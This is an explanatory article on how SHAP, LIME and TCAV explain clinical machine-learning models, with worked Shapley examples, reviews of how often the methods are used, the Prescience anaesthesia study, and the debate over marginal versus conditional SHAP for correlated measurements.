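# SHAP, LIME and TCAV in clinical models: what the explanations measure and how far they can be trusted

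## What an explanation of a clinical model is meant to show

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) are methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. In medicine, researchers mostly apply them to classifiers, programs that take data about a patient and return a category ("malignant") or a probability (a 15% risk of death within 28 days). A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes. The more flexible classifiers, which engineers call black boxes, combine thousands or millions of learned numbers, and a person can't tell from those numbers why one patient scored high and another low.

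### Three kinds of clinical classifier

Many risk scores use tabular data from health records, such as age, blood tests, vital signs and drugs. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of such models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. One of the models estimates the risk that a patient with sepsis and acute respiratory failure will die within 28 days. Its developers trained it on one public database of intensive-care records and tested it on another. Its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.81 on the training data and 0.71 on the second database. Some of what the model had learned did not carry over to the second database, and the AUC alone is not enough to identify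 which part.

Image models take the pixels of a scan as input. A typical one is a neural network that predicts whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The network passes the image through many layers of simple calculations, and the intermediate results are called activations.

Other classifiers work on text. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) deals with language models that predict a patient's discharge from clinical notes. Text poses its own problem because a note may already indicate the answer. If a nurse has written that the family will collect the patient tomorrow, a model can predict discharge without using any information about the patient's condition.

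### Attributions, heatmaps and concepts

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for a trained model's output without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a regression with a few coefficients.

Most post hoc methods in medicine produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average patient has a predicted risk of 10% and one particular patient has a predicted risk of 15%. The attribution splits the five-percentage-point difference into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication.

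In an image, the features are pixels or regions, and software draws the attribution over the picture as a coloured heatmap, also called a saliency map. Radiology papers often use Grad-CAM, which computes the heatmap from a network's activations. In a text, the features are words, and displaying attributions this way suits clinical work less well. *CHiRPE* (2026) concerns a classifier that estimates psychosis risk from interview transcripts. Standard SHAP displays for such a model either list single words without context or colour an entire transcript, whereas clinicians reason from summaries organised around concepts.

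*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats attribution as a narrow part of explanation, which also includes explanations by example, rule and concept. TCAV, a concept-based method, uses an idea that a doctor has named, such as an irregular border, and does not score pixels.

Explanations can also be local, covering one patient, or global, covering a whole class or cohort. Padmanabhan and colleagues show both on a heart-disease dataset of 1,189 people. Across the cohort, the type of chest pain ranked among the features that mattered most to their model, but that ranking can't be used to work out how each feature affected one person's prediction. For patient 22, chosen at random, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15, while the slope of a segment of the heart trace raised it by 0.14.

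SHAP gives how much each feature moved one patient's prediction away from the average prediction for a reference group. LIME gives the features that a simple model needs to approximate the complex model on cases close to that patient. TCAV gives the fraction of cases in a class whose prediction would rise if the network's activations moved slightly towards a named concept.

### Faithful or merely plausible

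In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define two separate qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model actually produces its output, and plausibility is how far it seems right to a human reader.

An invented case shows how they can differ. Two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a pneumonia model. Hospital A takes the sicker patients, and 40% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 5% at hospital B. Technicians at hospital A also place a small metal marker beside the patient's shoulder, which appears in the corner of every X-ray they take. The model learns to detect the marker and learns nothing about lungs. It gives a 40% probability of pneumonia when the marker is present and 5% when it is absent.

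A patient with pneumonia in the right lung has an X-ray at hospital A, and the model returns 40%. The explanation software has a fault that makes it colour the right lung on every film, whatever the model has computed. A radiologist sees colour over the diseased lung and is satisfied, so the heatmap is plausible. It is also unfaithful, because the output depends on the marker. Covering the marker would lower the output to 5%, while covering the lung would leave it at 40%. An engineer then repairs the fault, and the software colours the marker instead. The new heatmap is faithful but implausible, because the radiologist finds it absurd.

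The faulty heatmap would look the same for a good model that did depend on the lung, so a radiologist cannot tell the two situations apart by studying the picture more closely. The marker example is plausible. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which found that a pneumonia model relied on hospital-specific artefacts in the X-rays.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because a rater who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make more accurate decisions, even though none of the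 highlights would correctly describe how the model worked.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, for a given task or region of inputs, rather than treated as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. In a hospital, a method might be faithful enough for a table of blood results but not for X-rays, or for most patients but not for an unusual few. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) apply the same two terms to biomedicine, and regard faithfulness as crucial and plausibility as important but dispensable.

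Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader who misinterprets it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examined text classifiers in which one component highlights some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg then trained a further model on the positions of the highlights, with the words removed. For one system on film reviews, this model recovered the classifier's decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained information about the decision that a person who read the highlighted words as the reasons would have missed. The experiment shows that the design did not prevent the classifier from using this information, but it does not prove that the classifier did so.

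### Four questions that readers confuse

Someone who sees "asthma: −3 points" beside a patient's risk score can take it as the answer to at least four questions: what the model used, what predicts the disease or its outcome, what causes either one, and what would change this patient's score.

A well-known case shows the difference between what a model uses, what predicts an outcome and what causes it. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount the finding of Caruana and colleagues (2015) that a pneumonia risk model had learned to give patients with asthma a lower risk. The model did use asthma, so a negative attribution for asthma would be faithful. Asthma also predicted a better outcome in the records, but the cause was the more aggressive treatment that doctors gave these patients. Deleting asthma from a patient's record would raise the risk score without changing how ill the patient was. Aggressive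 treatment would help the patient, but it wouldn't change the score unless treatment was one of the model's inputs.

Feature attributions are meant to show what the model used, and the most common way to overinterpret them is to read them as claims about causes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists this among the common misreadings by doctors who receive SHAP values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference group, and the numbers become causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state and data seldom satisfy. *FADO* (2026) uses five small artificial systems with known causal structure to show that ranking features by SHAP can give a different order from ranking them by the true effect of intervening on each one.

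The difference between what the model used and what predicts the disease is easier to overlook. Two blood tests may carry nearly the same information, and a model may use only one of them. An explanation that gives the other test a score of zero describes the model correctly, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know which tests predict the disease. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the method should depend on the aim. It gives two cases: a loan applicant who needs to know why the model produced its decision, and a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a trait. A different version of SHAP worked better for each.

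### Who wants explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper names three uses for an explanation: to debug a model, to take advice from it and to dispute its decision. Developers who debug a model need faithfulness above all, because they want to know whether an error came from using the wrong part of the input or from drawing a wrong conclusion about the right part. In the invented case, the absurd picture of the marker is the one that would help them.

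Clinicians using a model are usually deciding whether to follow its advice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, argues that a surgeon cannot reasonably act on an estimate without some way to question it. The surgeon needs a local explanation, which explains the estimate for the individual patient. Published models seldom provide one. In the sepsis studies, Mazza and colleagues found mostly global rankings of features, and few studies connected an explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or how clinicians behaved.

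Disputes are a matter for patients and their lawyers, and regulators also have an interest in explanations. Fotopoulos (2026) reports in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* that the EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI in products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires its operation to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in January 2025 with seven steps for judging the credibility of an AI model.

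### How common the methods are in medical papers

The answer depends heavily on the field. Six recent reviews collected studies by disease or clinical setting, whether or not the studies explained their models, so their counts reflect ordinary practice. One is the sepsis review. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) covered 17 specialties, and *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) covered surgery. The other three are *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*.

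| Field | Studies | With any explanation method | SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 64 (85%) | SHAP the most frequent method |
| Palliative care | 121 | 61 (50%) | SHAP in 9, LIME in 1 |
| Surgical risk | 190 | 56 (29%) | SHAP the most frequent method |
| Decision support, 17 specialties | 50 | 13 (26%) | SHAP in 13, one of them with LIME |
| Brain tumours on MRI | 213 | 40 (19%) | among the three most common, with Grad-CAM |
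| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 (9%) | SHAP in 7, two of them with LIME |

Across the reviews, 250 of 818 studies (about three in ten) explained their models in some way, though a few studies may appear in more than one review. In palliative care, most of the explanations simply ranked features by importance.

Reviews that include only papers with explanations give much higher figures. These figures show which methods medical researchers choose, not how often they explain their models at all. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues) found SHAP in 21 of 36 such studies, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 black-box models with post hoc explanations among those that predict infection after surgery. Of these, 18 paired SHAP with an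 ensemble, a model that combines many simpler ones.

In cancer imaging, the choice of explanation method varies with the type of scan. Fotopoulos reviewed 371 studies and found SHAP in 50 of 139 on CT but in only 3 of 46 on mammography, where 19 used Grad-CAM. Only three studies fell into the review's category for local methods such as LIME, though LIME also appears among the 13 studies that combined several kinds of explanation. None of these reviews lists TCAV among the most common methods. Popularity is weak evidence of quality here. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to habit in the field rather than systematic comparison.

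Few of the cancer-imaging studies tested whether their explanations were faithful. Of the 371 studies, 178 reported no check on the explanation. Of the 193 that reported one, 104 relied mainly on doctors or other users, who typically judged whether the explanation looked reasonable. Another 74 combined methods, most often including expert feedback. Ten used quantitative metrics, but most of those metrics measured the accuracy of the prediction, which can be high even when the model relies on a marker in the corner of the film.

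## SHAP: dividing one patient's predicted risk among the inputs

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing what a group earns together among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is how much the profit rises when that employee joins, averaged over every possible order of arrival. SHAP treats the patient's features as the employees and the model's output as the profit.

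### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death in intensive care from two features: blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. One patient has high lactate and low blood pressure, and the model gives these outputs:

| What the model knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature (the baseline) | 0.10 |
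| High lactate alone | 0.30 |
| Low blood pressure alone | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

SHAP divides the 0.50 difference between the patient's predicted risk of 0.60 and the baseline of 0.10 among the inputs. If lactate is added first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.20, and blood pressure then adds 0.30. If blood pressure is added first, it contributes 0.10 and lactate then adds 0.40. The average over the two orders is 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for blood pressure, which sum to 0.50.

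For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of features without feature i, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i is added. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i. Σ adds up the results for every possible S, including the empty set. With two features, each S has a weight of one half, which gives the simple average above.

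If the two effects in the example simply added up, the risk with both would be 0.40. The other 0.20 comes from the interaction between them, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. Lactate's 0.30 is therefore 0.20 from its own effect and 0.10 from the interaction, but SHAP reports only the total. A different model that returns 0.40 for lactate alone, 0.30 for low blood pressure alone and 0.60 for both has no interaction, yet its SHAP values are also 0.30 and 0.20.

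*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposed SHAP interaction values, which give each feature a main effect and each pair of features a separate interaction. In the example, the main effects are 0.20 and 0.10 and the interaction is 0.20. The paper also describes a model trained on 14,407 people from a US health survey to predict death over about twenty years. In that model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. An ordinary SHAP value merges that age effect into the number for blood pressure. Separating the effects makes the explanation longer, because the survey's 79 features form 3,081 pairs.

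### What the uniqueness theorem settles

There are other ways to split 0.50 between two features. The argument for Shapley's rests on four axioms, or requirements the split should meet. Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the values to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Symmetry requires two features to receive equal values if they make the same difference whatever else is known. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never makes a difference. Additivity requires that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

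Shapley proved that his formula is the only division that satisfies all four. Simpler rules break at least one. An equal split among all features, for example, would give credit to a feature that never affected the prediction. An older method for decision trees credits features only in the order the tree tests them. If a tree tested lactate first, lactate would get 0.20 and blood pressure 0.30. A tree that tested blood pressure first could make identical predictions, yet lactate would get 0.40 and blood pressure 0.10. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this method favours features tested late in the tree.

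The theorem assumes that the function v, which game theorists call the game, already has a value for every set of features. A trained model does not supply this function, because most models need a number in every input and have no output for a patient whose lactate is unknown. Computing Shapley values therefore requires choosing how to treat unknown inputs, and each choice defines a different game with its own unique set of Shapley values.

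Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this variety means the uniqueness result is no reason to prefer one version of SHAP. Chen and colleagues reply in part that every version satisfies the axioms, but for its own game and not necessarily for the model. As a result, when features are correlated, some games give a non-zero value to a feature that the model does not use. The theorem is a good reason to use Shapley's division once the game is fixed, but it does not help in choosing the game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes that choice as often the most consequential one in the procedure.

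### The original claims

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is that features missing from the input get a value of zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's value must not fall. The theorem holds for a given way of handling absent features, a condition that summaries often omit.

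Lundberg and Lee also claimed that SHAP agrees better with human intuition than LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Their evidence came from small online studies. In one, 30 people learned a rule that gave a sickness score of 5 points for fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. They then divided the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms between fever and cough. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, and the participants' answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. The participants knew the whole rule, so the study tested whether SHAP divides credit as people would.

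### Background data: compared with whom?

SHAP usually fills in absent features from background data, a set of reference patients. To find the output for "high lactate alone", the software takes one background patient, replaces only the lactate result with that of the patient whose prediction is being explained, and runs the model. It repeats this for every background patient and averages the outputs. The baseline is the model's average output for the unaltered background patients.

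Every SHAP value is therefore a comparison with the reference group. In a linear model, for example, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's measurement and the reference group's average. If the predicted risk rises by 0.05 for each unit of lactate and the patient's lactate is 4, the SHAP value for lactate is +0.15 against healthy adults (average 1), +0.05 against intensive-care patients (average 3) and −0.05 against patients in shock (average 5), even though the model and the patient are the same.

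The software's documentation has a similar demonstration, SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, based loosely on the Titanic. In its simulated data all women and children survive and all adult men die. The model correctly predicts survival, an output of 1, for a young boy. Four reference groups give four explanations:

| Reference group | Baseline | Value for being young | Value for being male |
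|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 0.76 | +0.385 | −0.145 |
| Those who died | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Those who survived | 1 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations are correct. The values computed against those who died explain why the boy lived when they did not. There is no difference to explain between him and young women, because the model gives them the same output as him.

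Some researchers use a single reference patient. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) describes attributions relative to an average healthy patient, which suits questions about how a patient departs from health. Chen and colleagues note that averages work less well for categories, because averaging a sex variable produces a patient who is half male and half female. Setting every reference value to zero is worse, because the attributions then depend on how the data are coded. In their example, being male has an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1.

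SHAP values also depend on the size of the background sample. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a neural network to predict death on data from 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They drew 100 random background samples at each of several sizes and recomputed the SHAP values for each. Going from 100 patients, the number the software's documentation suggested, to 1,000 cut the variance of the values by between 80% and 96%, depending on the variable. The ranking of variables still differed between samples, with average agreement rising only from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means the same order. Variables in the middle of the ranking moved most, so a claim that one came eighth rather than eleventh deserves little weight. The study covers one dataset and one network, but its recommendation to use as large a background sample as computing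 resources allow is easy to follow.

The composition of the background sample matters as well as its size. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) uses records from the same intensive-care database, where 8.8% of patients had the outcome, and recommends a background in which half the patients did. This gives patients with and without the outcome similar weight in the baseline. But the baseline is then no longer the average risk on the ward, and a clinician who assumes that it is will misread every bar in the plot.

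### When there are too many subsets

The exact formula uses the model's output for every subset of features, averaged over the background patients. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, which means four in the lactate example but more than a million with 20 features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and uses only a sample of the subsets. It writes each sampled subset as a row of ones and zeros, one for a known feature and zero for an absent one, and computes v(S) from the background data. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from the ones and zeros. The coefficients of the regression are the estimated SHAP values. Each subset has this weight:

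w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, each subset of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and each subset of two has a weight of 0.125. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show a feature's effect when almost none or almost all of the other features are known. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the prediction exactly.

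In the lactate example, the single-feature outputs alone would give coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, but the two must add up to 0.50. The regression splits the missing 0.20 equally between them, giving 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the average over orders.

KernelSHAP samples subsets of the inputs at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies two more sources of variation, the choice of background patients and the training of the model itself. The three are hard to separate in practice.

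TreeSHAP does not need to sample subsets for models built from decision trees, a common type in clinical risk prediction. A tree sends each patient through a series of tests to an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether a patient reaches it, so the algorithm can work out what each leaf contributes across all subsets during a pass through the tree, without running the model on each subset. It adds these contributions within each tree and then, because of additivity, across the trees. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

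TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version fills in absent features with values from background patients, as described above. The path-dependent version needs no separate background set. When it reaches a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. If 30% of those patients had lactate above the threshold, the high-lactate branch gets a weight of 0.3 and the other gets 0.7. Neither version has sampling noise from subsets, but the two can give different values for the same patient because they treat absent features differently. A paper that reports only "TreeSHAP" therefore leaves out part of its method.

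### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot shows one patient's prediction. It starts with the baseline at the bottom, and each row above adds to the total with a red bar pointing right or subtracts from it with a blue bar pointing left. The top row ends at the model's output. In the lactate example, the plot would start at 0.10, rise to 0.30 with blood pressure and end at 0.60 with lactate. The bars are ordered by size, not by when events happened to the patient. The software shows ten rows by default and merges the smallest contributions into one.

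For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree-ensemble program, the horizontal axis is in log-odds by default, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* page. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A contribution of +1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so it has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. It would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

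If the lactate example used a single reference patient, the baseline in log-odds would be −2.20 and the prediction, also in log-odds, would be 0.41. Lactate would have a SHAP value of 1.57 and blood pressure 1.03. The 1.57 can't be a change in probability, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The scale also affects the interaction's share of the rise, which is 40% in probability but only 17% in log-odds.

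A beeswarm plot shows a whole cohort, with a row for each feature and a dot for each patient in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the patient's SHAP value for that feature, and dots pile up where many patients have similar values. Colour shows the measurement itself, usually red for high and blue for low. If the red dots for lactate lie on the right, high lactate raises the model's predictions. Red means something different in a waterfall plot, where it marks a contribution that raises the output.

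The rows normally run from the largest average absolute SHAP value to the smallest. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, this order favours features with a moderate effect on many people over those with a large effect on a few. In the survey data of Lundberg and colleagues, many medical tests had long tails of dots to the right. Such a test could rank low for the cohort and still dominate the prediction for a person with a very abnormal result.

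### An early system for the operating theatre

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, applied these ideas to low blood oxygen under general anaesthesia. They developed their system, Prescience, on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals and published the work in a journal in October 2018. One tree-based model estimated before surgery the risk that the patient's oxygen level would drop at any point during the operation. Another used 3,905 features to estimate, during surgery, the risk of a drop within the next five minutes.

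The team grouped related features and replaced the full background data with 20 typical cases to produce explanations within seconds. They computed Shapley values in log-odds and displayed them as multipliers of the odds, since adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. In one example, a normal pulse reduced the odds, while a low volume of air per breath, a high body mass index and other factors increased them. Multiplying 0.75, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 together gave odds 2.4 times the typical level.

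Five anaesthetists then estimated the risk in recorded cases, 198 before surgery and 523 at moments during it. Each saw Prescience's risk estimate and explanation for about half the cases and only the patient data for the rest. With Prescience, their average AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 before surgery and from 0.66 to 0.78 during it.

The test cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because every anaesthetist who saw the predicted risk also saw an explanation. The predicted risk may account for the whole gain. Prescience alone scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the anaesthetists who used it, and Lundberg and colleagues concluded that doctors who moved away from its estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations helped doctors spot the system's mistakes, they did not help enough for the doctors to match its scores.

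The team checked the explanations against the model by replacing a feature with values from other cases, measuring how far the output moved and comparing that change with the Shapley value. The two agreed closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit) and for the concentration of inhaled oxygen (0.81). This is evidence that the calculation worked, though both methods fill in features from other patients and would share any fault in that step. Rankings of the features also showed that the predictions before surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One was a major trauma centre with more patients at risk, so the predictions reflected a real difference that might not hold elsewhere.

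The paper's best-known figure, 2.4 million more episodes anticipated each year in the United States, is an extrapolation from this small test, based on the assumption that doctors currently anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with Prescience. The team's university, the University of Washington (2018), said the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases for the test during surgery and that the system was not yet ready for operating rooms. By August 2026 SHAP had become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*), but the field still had no standard way to evaluate the explanations, and few of the models were used in patient care.

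## Correlated measurements and the two versions of SHAP

SHAP needs values for the features it treats as unknown. Marginal SHAP takes them from background patients, as in the previous section, regardless of this patient's known features. Conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given those features. Papers also call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold.

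The two versions give the same values when the features are independent, but clinical measurements rarely are. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure tend to rise together, and body mass index is calculated from height and weight.

### A marker that the model does not use

Suppose two blood markers both measure kidney function. Each is standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A model outputs the value of marker 1 and does not use marker 2. One patient has a value of 2 on both markers, so the output is 2, against a baseline of 0.

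| What is known about the patient | Output in marginal SHAP | Output in conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither marker | 0 | 0 |
| Marker 1 alone | 2 | 2 |
| Marker 2 alone | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both markers | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when marker 2 alone is known. Marginal SHAP then fills in marker 1 with its values from all the background patients, which average 0. Conditional SHAP uses the values expected in patients whose marker 2 is also 2, which average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

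The marginal SHAP values, averaged over the two orders, are 2 for marker 1 and 0 for marker 2. In the conditional version, marker 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 1.1. Marker 2 adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.9. Marker 2 therefore gets 45% of the credit even though it never affects the output.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for the conditional values in any linear model with two standardised features:

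φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

β₁ and β₂ are the model's coefficients, x₁ and x₂ are the patient's measurements, and ρ is the correlation. The first term on each line is the marginal value, and the second moves credit between the features. For a patient with 1.5 on marker 1 and 2 on marker 2, a fairly ordinary combination at this correlation, the conditional values are 0.6 and 0.9. The unused marker gets the longer bar in the plot.

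### Setting a value or learning it

Whether the 0.9 is a mistake depends on what a SHAP value is supposed to measure. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it is. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, however the measured quantities are causally related in the patient's body, so an analyst should find out what one input contributes by setting it without changing the others.

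Setting an input is different from learning its value. A doctor who learns that marker 2 is high will expect marker 1 to be high too, but entering a higher value for marker 2 does not change marker 1. The inputs that have not been set keep their usual distribution, which marginal SHAP averages over.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in its conditional form and used the marginal calculation to approximate it, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal calculation correct and the conditional definition mistaken. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from making the software conditional in an attempt to improve it.

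Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had proposed such an improvement. They accept the original definition, in which the output for a set of features should resemble the prediction when only those features are known. The conditional expectation estimates that prediction with the smallest average squared error. Under this definition, KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent is an estimation error, and the remedy is to estimate the conditional distribution without that assumption. One of their estimators gives more weight to training cases that resemble the case being explained on the known features. Another assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

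The two teams' experiments cannot settle whether SHAP should estimate conditional or marginal values, because each team measured accuracy against only one of the two. Aas and colleagues simulated ten skewed, correlated features and measured error as the distance from the true conditional values. The average error was 1.18 for KernelSHAP and 0.20 for their best estimator. TreeSHAP, which was supposed to account for some of the dependence, also had an error of 1.18. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and found that marginal SHAP was more accurate, but their standard was the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which is the marginal value.

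Rozenfeld adds a causal objection to the conditional version. With two features, each conditional value is the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. If marker 1 causes marker 2, marker 1 gets all the credit for its effects, and the values are 2 for marker 1 and 0 for marker 2. If marker 2 causes marker 1, the values are 0.2 and 1.8. The averages are 1.1 and 0.9, although a third factor, the state of the kidneys, may drive both markers. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and is unsound. That conclusion holds if the SHAP value is meant to be a causal effect, but it is weaker if the value is meant to show how much each measurement reveals about the model's output.

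### Patients who could not exist

The marginal version also has a problem, because it often runs the model on marker combinations that are rare in real patients. When only marker 1 is known, the software combines the patient's marker 1 value of 2 with the marker 2 value of every background patient. If both markers follow a normal distribution, about five in six of these artificial patients have a marker 2 value outside the range that contains 95% of real patients whose marker 1 is 2. This does no harm in the kidney example because the model does not use marker 2. But a complex model that uses both markers has little or no training data to guide its output for such patients.

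Some artificial patients are impossible as well as rare. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence, and a clinical equivalent would be a patient whose body mass index contradicts their height and weight. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) treats this problem as a reason to abandon the marginal version. (The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) Rozenfeld sees the problem as a practical one, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and one that engineers can often reduce.

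Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice between the two versions as a catch-22. Their example against the marginal version is a model with three inputs, one of which is the product of the other two. Filling in the product separately almost always creates an impossible input, so the explanation reflects how the model behaves on inputs that no real case could have.

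They object to the conditional version because its values depend on which features the analyst counts. The intensive-care example in the previous section had SHAP values of 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for low blood pressure. Suppose the database also stores the lactate result in a second unit, and the analyst counts this copy as a third feature. Blood pressure now comes after at least one lactate entry in four of the six possible orders, instead of one of two, and it adds more to the risk once lactate is known. Its conditional value rises to 0.23, while each lactate entry gets 0.13. Blood pressure now ranks first instead of second, although every prediction is unchanged.

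The conditional version also needs an estimate of how the unknown features behave for every possible set of known ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of extra modelling, much of it about relationships that the model being explained may not have captured. Any errors in this modelling carry over into the explanation.

Explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs are also open to manipulation, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) note in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Two of the three had argued for the marginal version with Janzing four years earlier. The 2023 paper proposes a compromise, ManifoldShap, which sets the known features and fills in the others as marginal SHAP does, but then discards combinations outside the region of realistic data. This only partly resolves the original dispute. In the kidney example, ManifoldShap would discard background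 patients whose marker 1 is too low to go with a marker 2 of 2. The average of the remaining values would then be above 0, so the unused marker would regain some credit.

### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues against looking for a single correct version. Its first example is similar to the kidney markers but uses real data. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the importance of the other features.

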